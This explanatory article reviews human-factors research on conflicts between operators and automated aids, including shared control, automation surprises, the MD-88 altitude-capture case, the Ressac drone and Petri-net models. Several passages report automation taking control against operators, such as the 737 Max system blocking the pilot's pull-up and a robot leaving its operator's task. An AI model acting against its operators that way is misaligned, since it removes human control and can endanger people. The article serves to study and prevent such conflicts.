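# Conflicts between human operators and automated decision aids: causes, forms and prevention

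## What does it mean for an operator and an automated aid to share a task?

People who fly aircraft, drive cars, direct air traffic or run industrial plants do much of this work with automated systems. An *automated aid* is a system that informs, advises or acts on a task for which a person, the *operator*, is also responsible. The operator and the aid share the task when both can influence its outcome. They are in *conflict* when their beliefs, goals or actions are incompatible in a way that matters for the task.

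Air traffic control offers a simple example. Two aircraft are flying at the same altitude on courses that cross at 68 degrees, and they will reach the crossing point together if nobody acts. Controllers call this a traffic conflict, which is different from a conflict between the controller and the aid. An aid on the radar screen detects the problem and gives an *advisory*, which is a recommendation of a specific action. It recommends a new heading for one aircraft, but the controller would have turned the other.

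Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, put 34 controllers in roughly this position in a simulator. The controllers could accept the advisory, adjust it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft left instead of right, or change its altitude instead of its heading. In the second of two simulations they could also reject the advisory, which let them move the other aircraft. Even when the operator's solution and the aid's move the same aircraft in the same direction, they may leave different gaps between the aircraft.

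An operator and an automated aid can disagree without either being wrong. In a NASA simulation, Prevôt, Mercer and colleagues gave two controllers the same airspace, arriving traffic and tools, and the two still used different strategies. An aid follows whatever order of preference its designers built into it. The National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) describes a tool that would try changes of speed and altitude first and offer a turn only if no such change was feasible. A controller who prefers turns would regularly disagree with that tool.

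### Advice, traded control and shared control

How a disagreement is resolved depends on whether the operator or the aid acts. In the example above, the aid only advises, and nothing happens to the aircraft until the controller acts. The controller can therefore settle the disagreement by ignoring the advisory.

Other aids take action themselves. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people operate undersea vehicles remotely, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) distinguished two ways a person can work with such an aid. A person and a computer trade control when they work on the same task at different times, and share control when they work on it at the same time.

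Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front, is an example of traded control. The driver hands over control of the speed, supervises, and takes it back when necessary. A driver who disagrees with the aid therefore has to notice what it is doing and step in while it is acting. An aid can also take control without the driver's consent, as when an emergency braking system overrides a driver who has not braked.

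Under shared control, the operator and the aid act at the same time. For example, a motor may apply torque to the steering wheel while the driver is holding it. The driver can then feel where the aid is steering, and a driver who wants to steer differently has to push against the motor. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) reserve the term for tasks that either party could do alone under the right conditions. This excludes a warning light, because the person still decides and acts without help. It also excludes the computer that stabilises an aerodynamically unstable military jet, because no pilot could do the computer's part, even though the two work at the same time. The paper notes that even human-factors specialists often say "shared control" when they mean that a person watches a machine work.

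One car can combine several arrangements. A driver using a torque-guided steering wheel and cruise control shares control of the steering with the car and trades control of the speed.

### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's report also contained a ten-level scale, which engineers still widely cite, for describing how much of a task a machine does. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) reproduce the commonly used condensed version in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 only one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts by itself. It always informs the operator afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if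 it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the operator altogether.

The scale is useful for a first description, and the controller's advisory sits at level 4 or 5. The title of the original table limited the scale to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole missions and teams. Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

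Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels form a ranking. Narrowing the options to a few is low on the scale, but if the operator has no other way to learn the options, the computer has already made a good part of the decision. They also object that the scale treats work as a sequence of steps, so it has no obvious place for two parties pushing on the same steering wheel. They found another gap that is important for conflicts. The original wording of level 6 has the computer inform the human "in plenty of time to stop it", but the table lists no function for stopping.

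Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, object on more practical grounds that such scales give no rules for moving between levels and don't allow anyone's role to change within a level, however the situation develops. They add that designers of autonomous systems often treat the operator as an infallible last resort.

### Bainbridge's argument

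Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had explained almost thirty years earlier why that is a poor assumption. Writing mainly about process plants, she argued that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, usually monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

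Taking over requires skill. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills of this kind deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching may control the plant like a novice, and then find it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the process or from a misjudged correction. Knowledge suffers too, because people retrieve quickly only what they use often. The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Something unusual has probably gone wrong by then, so this operator needs more skill and a lighter workload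 than average.

Monitoring is also difficult. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where hardly anything happens. An alarm can take over that part of the job, but Bainbridge saw a deeper difficulty in monitoring the computer's decisions, and called it "an impossible task". The plant has a computer because it decides faster and takes more factors into account than a person can, so the operator cannot check its decisions as they come and can only judge whether they look acceptable. And if the owners bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two differ.

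Bainbridge argued that an operator who does not believe the computer will want to go back through its decisions to find where the two disagree. The operator can do this only if the computer uses methods, and works at a pace, that a person can follow. She concluded that where people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, designers have to make the computer work this way, even if another method would be technically more efficient.

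In routine conditions, the operator and the aid will mostly reach compatible judgements, and when they don't, there is usually time to find out why. Serious disagreement is more likely when the aid has met conditions its designers did not foresee, and by then the operator is out of practice, short of information and in a hurry. The automation may even have hidden the problem, because a control system that compensates for a slowly growing fault keeps the readings steady until it can no longer compensate. Operators may also be more inclined to intervene under pressure. Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko (1972), who observed that people let the computer do most of the work when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy.

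Bainbridge supported the argument with scattered studies, and the claim that skills fade is hard to test. A proper experiment would need one group of operators who keep using the automation and another who agree to do without it for a long time. According to de Winter and colleagues, experimental evidence is scarce and what exists is correlational. In one simulator study they describe, short-haul pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who presumably make fewer landings a year, but the two groups flew different types of aircraft. A laboratory experiment from 1958 is better controlled, although it involved no automation. Ammons and others had people practise keeping a model plane level and pointed straight ahead. Those who came back after one or two years did worse for roughly fifteen minutes and then recovered. That is reassuring for an operator who has an hour to settle in, but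 not for a driver who has to take over within seconds.

There is less doubt that automation has produced the kind of jobs Bainbridge feared. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

### Overreliance and underreliance

An operator can misjudge an aid in either direction. *Overreliance* means following automated advice when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. Much of the literature speaks of *misuse* and *disuse* instead. Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse in 1997 as overreliance on automation, and disuse as its neglect or underutilization. The older words reach somewhat further, since they also cover a person who leaves a system running and stops watching it, or who never switches it on. (Parasuraman and Riley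 had a third term, abuse, for designers and managers who automate a function without regard for what this does to the operator's performance.)

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of operators relying on automation too much and too little. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers, undermining the controllers' potential benefits. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

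An operator who relies too much on an aid may fail to act because the aid gave no advice. Psychologists call this an error of omission, and they call it an error of commission when someone follows advice that other available indicators contradict. Both kinds of error can be fatal. De Winter and his co-authors cite a review of 158 such errors by drivers using satellite navigation, 28% of which involved a death.

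*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) reports experiments suggesting that whether people rely too much or too little on an automated aid depends on circumstances as well as on the person. Participants saw about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and had to say whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. An automated detector gave its answer first, and was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. The participants' estimated probability of error was 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. The researchers took this as a sign that overreliance was more common than underreliance.

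In other experiments with the same kind of pictures, participants answered before they saw the detector's answer. Afterwards they had to choose whether their own answers or the detector's, on ten randomly drawn trials, would earn them cafeteria coupons. Of those who had learned that the detector was far better than they were, 81% still chose their own answers.

The two results measure different things. One is an error rate over many quick judgements, and the other is a single choice about whom to bet on. The error rates also include mistakes that participants would have made without any detector. The experiments do show that people can rely on an aid in one setting and refuse a better one in another, so a designer cannot correct both failings just by making operators more trusting or more suspicious.

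### Why agreement is not the aim

Eliminating all disagreement between operators and automated aids would be a mistake, because an operator who never contradicts a faulty aid is no safeguard against its faults. The problem on the *Royal Majesty* was that nobody acted against the navigation system for 24 hours.

An operator can also agree with an aid without checking its advice. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a study by Layton, Smith and McCoy in which an aid proposed a poor flight plan to pilots. Many of these pilots explored fewer alternatives than pilots who had received no proposal, yet a log of such a session would show no conflict between operator and aid.

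Some arithmetic shows what an operator has to do to be useful. Suppose an aid is right in 90 cases out of 100. An operator who accepts everything also gets 90 right, and adds nothing. Another operator corrects five of the ten errors but also overturns nine of the 90 correct answers, and the pair ends up with 86, worse than the aid alone. More generally, let *r* be the probability that the aid is right, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the operator corrects, and *u* the share of its right answers that the operator spoils. The pair is right with probability *r*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *r*)*c*, which beats the aid's own *r* only if

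(1 − *r*)*c* > *ru*.

When *r* is 0.9, *c* has to be more than nine times *u*. An operator with a better aid has to be more selective about when to disagree with it.

This assumes that all errors are equally serious, which is rarely true in practice. If an unnoticed error causes a collision and a needless correction uses some extra fuel, an operator who often overrules the aid for no good reason may still be worth having. The aid that performs best alone is also not necessarily the best partner. In a 1985 analysis of monitoring tasks, cited by Dzindolet and colleagues, Sorkin and Woods showed that the alarm threshold that worked best for the aid alone did not work best for the aid and operator together.

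## What forms do conflicts take, and what causes them?

Whether an operator should give way to an aid depends partly on why the two disagree, which can be hard to tell from their actions. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais distinguish three kinds of conflict in *What the heck is it doing?*. Their examples involve two parties controlling the same aircraft, who may be a pilot and an autopilot. The paper treats pilot and autopilot alike because an autopilot can change its own mode without the pilot's consent, and sometimes despite what the pilot does.

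In a *logical conflict*, the parties have contradictory goals. The aircraft is at 4,000 feet, and one party wants to climb to 6,000 feet while the other wants to descend to 2,000. (An autopilot's goal is simply a target that somebody entered or a designer built in.)

In a *knowledge conflict*, the parties have the same goal but different information. For example, both want the aircraft to be at 5,000 feet, but one estimates that it is at 6,000 feet and the other that it is at 4,000, so the first starts to descend and the second to climb.

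In a *physical conflict*, the parties need the same limited resource for goals that don't contradict each other. For example, one party may need thrust to climb at a certain rate while the other needs it for a turn, and the engines may not produce enough for both.

The logical conflict and the knowledge conflict look the same at the controls, because in both one party pushes the nose down while the other pulls it up. They need different remedies. A reliable altimeter that both parties use would end the knowledge conflict, but it would not help parties that want to be at different altitudes. Those parties need a compromise or a rule about whose goal comes first. The parties competing for thrust need a way to divide it or take turns.

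The causes differ too. Logical conflicts come from goals that were set separately. Pizziol and colleagues add that the goals need not be strictly incompatible, since it may be enough that one party cannot accept a trade-off. Automated aids often cannot. For example, a driver who wants to reach 100 km/h to finish overtaking might settle for 90, but a speed limiter fixed at 80 cannot adjust. Physical conflicts arise when two plans use the same resource and nobody has checked that there is enough for both. Knowledge conflicts arise when one party lacks or has misread information that the other has, often because something changed and only one of them registered it. The paper's two real cases are both knowledge conflicts. In one, an MD-88 airliner kept climbing past its target altitude, and in the other, a drone resumed its flight plan at a point its crew did not expect.

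Pizziol and colleagues define a conflict as a situation in which the parties' actions tend to take the system to different states, and the difference matters for safety or for the mission. Each party may be acting sensibly within its own plan. The definition suits autopilots better than purely advisory aids, which take no action themselves. The classification is still useful for advisory aids, because the operator may disagree with an advisory for any of the same reasons.

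One conflict can also belong to several classes. *Authority management in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) describes an experiment in which a ground robot with a failing battery began returning to base while its operator was trying to identify a target. The two goals were contradictory, both depended on the same robot, and most operators did not understand why it was leaving. A designer who only supplied the missing information would still have to decide whether the target or the battery came first.

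### Observation, interpretation and action

Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, classifies conflicts by the stage at which the human and the AI diverge. They may observe different values, interpret their observations differently, or take different actions. Wen writes mainly about process plants and uses "AI" broadly, for any control system with a sensor, a controller and an actuator (the part that carries out the controller's command).

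A conflict typically begins with observation, then moves to interpretation and action. For example, the operator and the controller have different readings of the level in a tank, so they draw different conclusions about whether it is overfilling, and one opens a valve that the other is closing. A conflict can also begin later, when the two interpret the same reading differently or when an action by one of them directly provokes it. Their actions then change the process, which affects what both observe next.

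Wen names sensor faults, cyberattacks, human error and sabotage as common causes. A sensor may stick at one value, drift slowly from the true value or be wrong by a constant amount. An attacker may inject false data, delay or block a signal, or change the setpoint, which is the value the controller is meant to maintain. Operators make mistakes when they start or shut down the plant, enter initial settings or do maintenance, and a saboteur can do much the same damage deliberately. These causes are hard to tell apart by their effects. For example, a reading frozen at its last value may come from a stuck sensor, injected data or a damaged instrument.

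Wen cites the Boeing 737 Max crashes as one example. In his brief account, a sensor fault activated an automatic system that pushed the aircraft into a dive and prevented the pilot from pulling up by hand. In his scheme, this conflict begins as a difference in observation and ends as a difference in action. Pizziol and colleagues would presumably call it a knowledge conflict, since the automation was acting on false information and no one disagreed about the goal of keeping the aircraft flying.

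The two classifications don't always match. Two parties with identical readings and interpretations may still want to fly at different altitudes. Wen's scheme would record that their actions differ, but not why. Competition for a resource fits even less well, because his measure of a conflict in action subtracts one party's control action from the other's. If two parties each demand 60% of the available thrust, the difference is zero, although together they need 120%. The classification by stages is most useful for locating a fault, but it leaves out most of what people would call a conflict of aims.

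### Can the size of a conflict be measured?

Wen's measure of a difference in observation is simple. Let *N* be the reading that both parties would have if nothing were wrong. The automation's reading is *N* plus any error from a sensor fault (*S*) and from a cyberattack (*C*). The operator's reading is *N* plus any human error (*H*) and any effect of sabotage (*I*). Subtracting the second from the first removes *N*:

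(*N* + *S* + *C*) − (*N* + *H* + *I*) = (*S* + *C*) − (*H* + *I*)

The difference between the two readings is therefore the errors on the machine's side minus the errors on the human side. Suppose the true temperature in a vessel is 100 degrees. If the automation reads 5 degrees too high and the operator reads 3 degrees too low, their readings are 105 and 97, and the difference is 5 − (−3) = 8 degrees. If both read 5 degrees too high, the difference is zero. By this measure there is no conflict, but both readings are wrong, and the operator and the automation will agree on a response to the wrong temperature.

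A sensor fault can easily affect both the operator and the controller, because an operator in a control room often looks at a display fed by the same sensor as the controller. The equation includes sensor faults only on the machine's side, so a shared fault would have to be entered a second time as human error, even though the operator read the display correctly. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed also has good reason to falsify both readings by the same amount.

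The difference doesn't show who is wrong, either. A difference of 8 could mean that the automation's value is 8 too high or that the operator's is 8 too low. Comparing the two can reveal only errors that they don't share, and finding shared errors requires a third, independent reading. The comparison still has some value as a warning sign, particularly over time, because the difference grows if the sensor is drifting. Wen treats a growing difference as a sign that the conflict is getting worse.

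Differences in interpretation are much harder to measure. Wen represents each party's interpretation as a list of probabilities, one for each thing the parties might be looking at, and uses *cross-entropy* as the distance between the lists. Machine learning engineers use this quantity to score a classifier's predictions against the correct labels. It is an odd measure of disagreement because it can be above zero even when the parties agree completely. If operator and automation both think an alarm is equally likely to be genuine or false, the cross-entropy of their lists is about 0.69. The result also depends on which party is entered first. If one gives the probabilities as 90% and 10% and the other as 50% and 50%, the distance is 0.69 in one direction and 1.20 in the other. The method also requires someone to find out the operator's probabilities. Wen assumes the numbers in his own example,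 which concerns the recognition of a helmet in an image, and concedes that human decision-making is still a black box.

He then turns distance into risk, by multiplying the probability of a conflict by its severity. The probability is meant to rise from 0, when the distance is zero, to 1, when the distance reaches some maximum. Below that maximum, the printed equation is

*P* = BETA.INV(*P*, *α*, *β*)

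BETA.INV is a spreadsheet function that takes a probability and returns the value below which a quantity with a beta distribution falls with that probability. The parameters *α* and *β* set the shape of the distribution. The equation cannot convert a distance into a probability because it has *P* on both sides and doesn't include the distance. For example, if *α* and *β* are both 2, the equation holds when *P* is 0, 0.5 or 1, whatever the distance is. If both are 1, it holds for any *P* between 0 and 1.

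This looks like a slip. The distance divided by its maximum probably belongs inside the brackets, which would produce a usable curve. One would still have to choose *α* and *β*, and the paper has no data on real conflicts to estimate them from.

Wen defines the severity of a conflict at distance *d* as eᵈ − 1, on the ground that severity naturally increases with distance. Many other functions also increase with distance, and he did not fit this one to any accident data. The result also depends on the units. The difference of 8 degrees in the example has a severity of about 2,980 if the degrees are Celsius, but about 1.8 million if it is converted to 14.4 degrees Fahrenheit. Even the assumption that larger differences are worse is doubtful for observations, because an operator will suspect the sensor if a reading is absurd but may not notice a reading that is slightly wrong.

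*A risk-based model for human-artificial intelligence conflict resolution in process systems* (Wen and Khan, 2024) extends this work to resolving conflicts. The 2023 formula is best treated as an outline of what a risk measure might contain. It could rank conflicts only after someone put the variables on a common scale and checked the curves against real events.

### Same cues, different weights

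People can also reach different decisions without any fault or attack, like the two controllers in Prevôt and colleagues' simulation. Psychologists explain such disagreements with the *lens model*, which goes back to Egon Brunswik. A person who has to judge something they can't observe directly, such as whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, relies on cues they can observe, such as its speed and range. The person gives each cue some weight, and judges well to the extent that the weights match how strongly the cues are actually connected with the truth. Two people who see the same cues but weight them differently will sometimes reach opposite conclusions.

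Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026), in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, apply the model to disagreements between people and AI systems. One of their examples is deciding whether an email is phishing, which means trying to trick the reader into giving something away. Possible cues are a missing signature block, grammatical errors and a forged sender address. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a mail filter and an employee each add up points for the cues they find and call the email phishing if it scores 50 or more.

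| Cue | Filter's points | Employee's points |
|---|---|---|
| No signature block | 10 | 20 |
| Grammatical errors | 20 | 60 |
| Forged sender address | 70 | 20 |

The filter gives a badly written, unsigned email from a genuine address a score of 30 and the employee gives it 80, so only the employee classifies it as phishing. The filter gives a well-written, signed email from a forged address a score of 70 and the employee gives it 20, so only the filter classifies it as phishing. Both times, the filter and the employee detect the same features and have the same goal. In Wen's terms, they differ in interpretation but not in observation, although none of his four causes has to be present.

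The three cues can occur in eight combinations, and the filter and the employee agree on the four in which grammatical errors and a forged address are either both present or both absent. If these two cues always occurred together, the filter and the employee would never disagree, even though they weight the cues very differently. The employee might work with the filter for years and conclude that they both judge emails in the same way. If phishers then learned to write better, forged addresses would appear without grammatical errors, and the two would start to disagree although neither had changed. A record of agreement is weak evidence that an operator and an aid reason alike, unless it includes cases in which different reasoning would lead to different answers.

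In this model, either party's weights may be wrong. If forged addresses nearly always mean phishing, and most bad grammar comes from colleagues in a hurry, the filter's weights are more accurate. To check this, someone needs to know which emails in a large sample were phishing.

People are also inconsistent. Researchers estimate a person's weights from a series of past judgements, and Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) describe how the same analysis measures consistency. The multiple correlation, *R*, indicates how closely the person's judgements follow the cues, and 1 − *R*² is the share of the variation in the judgements that is unrelated to the cues. Suppose the employee adopts the filter's weights but applies them unevenly, with an *R* of 0.8, while the filter applies them perfectly, with an *R* of 1. If the employee's lapses are random, the correlation between their scores will be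 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The employee and the filter will still classify some emails differently despite using the same weights, so discussing the weights further would not help.

Doherty and colleagues report that showing people how much weight they give each cue helps them learn complex tasks much better than telling them the outcomes does, and that this feedback has proved useful in resolving disagreements. Hundreds of studies have found it useful to model judgment as a sum of weighted cues, though Doherty and colleagues don't claim that people add up cues this way in their heads.

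It is less clear how far the method applies to an operator and an aid. A filter with three weights can display them, but a deep neural network has no comparably short list of weights to display. People may also weight a cue according to who supplies it. In a study by Matthews and colleagues, participants judged whether a human figure was a security threat, using some cues they could see and others that a human or AI partner reported from sensors. Participants generally used the cues fairly rationally, but they gave signs of aggression less weight when the partner reported them than when they saw the signs themselves.

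Matthews and colleagues also think comparing weights will settle only some disagreements. If operators regard an AI system as a tool, they will treat a disagreement as a technical matter and look at the evidence and the method. If they regard it as a teammate, they may take the disagreement personally, or object to the role it has taken. One of the examples Matthews and colleagues give is a robot that assigns a skilled professional to clean up after it, a conflict that analyzing cues would do little to resolve. They describe their new theory as preliminary because there are still few systems with which people could have such conflicts. The theory is mainly about how the operator sees the conflict, so it can be combined with either of the other classifications.

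### Who may take the controls?

When two parties try to use the same control, the result depends on what each is entitled to do, whatever the reason for their disagreement. Mercier and colleagues, and later Tessier and Dehais, describe these entitlements as grades of *authority* over a resource. A resource can be physical, such as a steering wheel or the energy in a battery, or it can be a piece of information, a task or a goal.

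The lowest grade is *access*, where a party can use the resource to pursue a goal but has to wait if the other party is using it. With *pre-emption*, a party can use the resource as soon as it needs to, taking it from the other if necessary. With *guaranteed control*, a party that has the resource can be certain that the other won't take it.

Authority is always relative to someone. A pilot may be able to take the controls from the autopilot but not from the captain. It is also a matter of gain and loss, because one party can have guaranteed control only if the other has no right of pre-emption. The main combinations for an operator and an automated aid are these:

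| Aid's right | Operator's right | What happens if both want the resource |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Access | Whoever has it keeps it until they release it |
| Access | Pre-emption | The operator can take it at any time and keep it |
| Pre-emption | Pre-emption | Each can take it from the other, again and again |
| None | Pre-emption | Only the operator can use it |

A fifth and a sixth combination reverse the roles in the second and fourth rows. Tessier and Dehais regard every combination as a potential conflict except mutual access, which they call cooperative. That exception seems too generous for urgent tasks, because a driver approaching a bend cannot wait for a malfunctioning aid to release the steering.

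Mutual pre-emption can cause conflicts, even though it seems fair because both parties have the same right to take control. For example, a robot driving to a waypoint might be allowed to take over the steering whenever it leaves its planned route, while its operator can take over at any time.

1. The operator takes the steering and turns left to look at something.
2. The robot leaves its route, so its software takes the steering back and turns right.
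3. The operator still wants to look, and takes the steering again.

The situation is now the same as after the first step. When one party takes the steering, the other still has a reason to want it and the right to take it back. The rules don't end the exchange, so it can continue until one party gives up or the robot hits something. If either the operator or the robot's software lost the right of pre-emption, the exchange would end as soon as the other took the steering.

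A conflict can continue even after it is settled who steers. Mercier and colleagues work through a similar case, in which the robot has access to the steering and the operator has pre-emption rights. Their method represents a plan as a network of interdependent resources. To reach its waypoint, the robot must carry out a navigation task, which requires energy, its position, a safe distance from obstacles and the steering. When the operator takes over with a joystick, he or she gets control of the steering immediately. But the robot's plan still relies on the steering, so the plan can't be carried out and the software has to look for another.

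Changes of authority can themselves cause conflicts, especially if one party doesn't expect them. Tessier and Dehais list several ways authority can change. An operator may take over because they have noticed a failure, or for reasons of their own. The automation may take over because the operator's action would break a limit, such as the aircraft's safe range of speeds and altitudes, or because the communication link is failing. There may also be nobody in control, for example if the autopilot has disconnected but the pilots, who are not flying, believe it is still on. They may have no reason to touch the controls until the aircraft does something they did not expect.

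## Why does automation surprise its operators, and can this be found in advance?

An *automation surprise* occurs when automation behaves in a way its operator did not expect. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) lists questions that pilots ask when this happens, including "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" A *mode* is a setting that determines how a system behaves. For example, an autopilot may climb at a fixed rate in one mode and at a fixed airspeed in another. *Mode confusion* occurs when the operator thinks the system is in a different mode from the one it is in, and so expects the wrong behavior. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes mode errors as a challenge for both design and training.

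According to Woods and Sarter, an automation surprise starts with a mismatch between what the crew think the automation is set up to do and what it is doing. The crew may have made a wrong entry, or the automation may have changed mode by itself, which engineers call an *indirect mode change*. Crews generally miss the mismatch on their displays and notice it only when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through its target altitude without levelling off. By then they may have little time to recover.

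Woods and Sarter found that automation was most likely to surprise its operators when three conditions occurred together: it acted without an instruction immediately beforehand, its operators didn't fully understand how it worked in different situations, and it gave them weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next.

### How often do pilots report surprises?

*Models of Automation Surprise* (de Boer and Dekker, 2017) draws on a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, who described the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" The pilots experienced about three surprises a year on average, an estimate first reported in *Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts). Few were serious. Only one pilot reported damage, and in 90% of cases the aircraft did not enter an undesired state. At that rate, a pilot would have an event worth reporting about once every three years.

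The true rate may be higher, because pilots can report only the surprises they noticed. Of those who said how they learned of their most recent surprise, 89% had discovered it themselves, 7% had learned of it from an alerting system and 5% from the other pilot.

The survey's evidence on causes is less clear. Pilots blamed a system malfunction in 63% of the 180 events they described. De Boer and Dekker interpret this as a lack of understanding, because aircraft systems are very reliable. They may well be right, but they are treating the most common answer as evidence of a cause the pilots did not give.

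The pilot survey also concludes that lack of knowledge (19%) matters more than too much trust (12%). But pilots could name several causes for one event, and the 12% is 38 of 315 answers. As a share of the 180 events, it is 21%. The 63% must be a share of events, because 63% of 315 answers would be about 198, more than the number of events. If the 19% is also a share of events, pilots named too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge. When they rated how often each plays a part in surprises generally, on a scale from 1 to 6, lack of knowledge averaged 3.1 and too much trust 2.9. The survey is better evidence that surprises are common than that either cause dominates.

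### The MD-88 that lost its altitude capture

The best-studied automation surprise occurred in a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Everett Palmer of NASA reported it in 1995, and Rushby (2002) uses it in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

The crew were flying level at 2,100 feet when air traffic control cleared them to climb to 5,000. The captain entered the new altitude, which armed the autopilot's *altitude capture*. While capture is armed, the aircraft will climb only as far as the selected altitude. Near that altitude, the autopilot switches by itself to a separate mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly, and disarms capture as it does so. This is what happened next:

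| Event | Capture armed? | Climb mode |
|---|---|---|
| Captain selects 5,000 feet and a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute | Yes | Vertical speed |
| At 4,000 feet, captain presses the airspeed button | Yes | Airspeed |
| Three seconds later, autopilot starts levelling off | No | Levelling off |
| A tenth of a second later, captain sets about 4,000 feet a minute | No | Vertical speed |
| Aircraft passes 5,000 feet | No | Vertical speed |

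The captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet as an altitude warning sounded.

His explanation was wrong, because altitude capture had armed and then disarmed. Until the autopilot began levelling off, he could change the rate of climb without changing the altitude at which the climb would end. A moment later, once levelling off had begun, the same action removed that altitude limit. The word for altitude capture disappeared from one window of the display, but nobody can read a display and stop a hand movement in a tenth of a second. He could have noticed it only afterwards, during the last few hundred feet of the climb.

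Pizziol and colleagues model this case with a *Petri net*, a diagram of states and transitions. Each circle represents a state, such as "capture armed", and a token in the circle marks that state as current. A transition can occur only if the circles leading into it contain the necessary tokens and the right event happens. It then removes those tokens and puts tokens in the circles that follow. A computer can work out which sequences of transitions are possible and where the net becomes blocked.

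In the MD-88's net, reaching the target altitude triggers a transition to altitude hold only if "capture armed" or "levelling off" holds a token. The autopilot had removed the token from "capture armed", and the captain's action removed the one from "levelling off", so the transition could not occur at 5,000 feet and the aircraft kept climbing.

### The drone that skipped a phase

In the second case, in July 2011, a team was testing planning software on Ressac, an unmanned helicopter belonging to the French aerospace laboratory Onera. The flight plan had three phases: fly to waypoint alpha, then to beta, then to gamma. A safety pilot could take over at any time with a switch that cut off the automation, but the software could not detect the switch's position.

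Ressac was flying to waypoint alpha when it began to rain, and the safety pilot took over to land it. On the way down he happened to fly it over alpha. The software registered that Ressac had reached the waypoint and moved on to phase 2. It also sent a message that would normally have updated the procedure on the ground pilot's screen, but the procedure could accept this message only while the autopilot was flying, so the update was lost.

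The rain stopped, and the safety pilot handed control back. Ressac set off for beta, but everyone on the ground expected it to continue to alpha. About a dozen people besides the pilots were following the test, and none of them understood what the helicopter was doing. They thought it had malfunctioned and began to panic.

In this net, the human side is blocked because the operators' procedure can move from phase 1 to phase 2 only when the message arrives, and the software will not send it again. The software is already in phase 2 and can continue as planned.

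### Hidden transitions and their two remedies

Pizziol and colleagues reduce such cases to a simple pattern. Suppose a device can be in state 1 or state 2, and the net has one token for the device's actual state and another for the state the operator believes it is in. A shared transition moves both tokens together. A *hidden transition* moves only the device's token, so the device is in state 2 while the operator still assumes state 1. Any later transition that requires both tokens to be in state 1 is now dead, meaning it can no longer fire.

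A computer can find dead transitions without a list of mismatches to look for. Searching for mismatched tokens would require someone to list every mismatch that matters, because the operator's "phase 1" and the software's "phase 2" are separate circles and the diagram has no rule against having a token in both. Pizziol and colleagues consider making such a list hardly possible.

One remedy is to require a shared decision. Ressac's software could have waited for the operators to confirm that phase 1 was over. That would have removed the hidden transition, but shared decisions are not always possible. An autopilot disconnects when the aircraft exceeds its maximum speed because it cannot fly the aircraft outside its safe range, and waiting for the pilot's consent would not change that.

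The other remedy is to inform the other party. This works well between two computers, provided the message arrives and the receiver updates its record. It is less reliable with a person, who may miss or misunderstand the message. *Towards an anticipatory agent to help pilots* (Dehais, Goudou and colleagues, 2005) describes a real flight in which the autopilot disconnected after an overspeed. The overspeed alarm had priority over the disconnection alarm, and the crew dealt with the speed without noticing that the autopilot was off.

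Pizziol and colleagues represent this uncertainty by giving the operator's token several possible positions after a message. The operator may know the new state, still assume the old one or, in a later version of the model, misread the message and assume a third. If a designer's diagram assumes that every message will be understood, the dead transition will disappear from the diagram but may remain in the cockpit.

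### Did the predicted conflicts occur?

Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, tested the method on an autopilot they had designed using features of real ones. They found three automatic transitions that could leave the Petri net blocked. They then put ten general aviation pilots, with between 55 and 12,000 flight hours, in a simulator and triggered all three transitions.

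In the first situation, air traffic control told the pilot to level off at once because another aircraft was approaching 600 feet above. The pilot's aircraft was within five knots of its maximum speed, so the autopilot began to climb to slow it down. In the second, a jet stream caused a brief overspeed shortly before the aircraft reached its target altitude of 11,000 feet. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft kept climbing. In the third, the aircraft neared its maximum speed while descending. The autopilot's protection required a climb, but the selected altitude was below the aircraft, so the autopilot levelled off instead.

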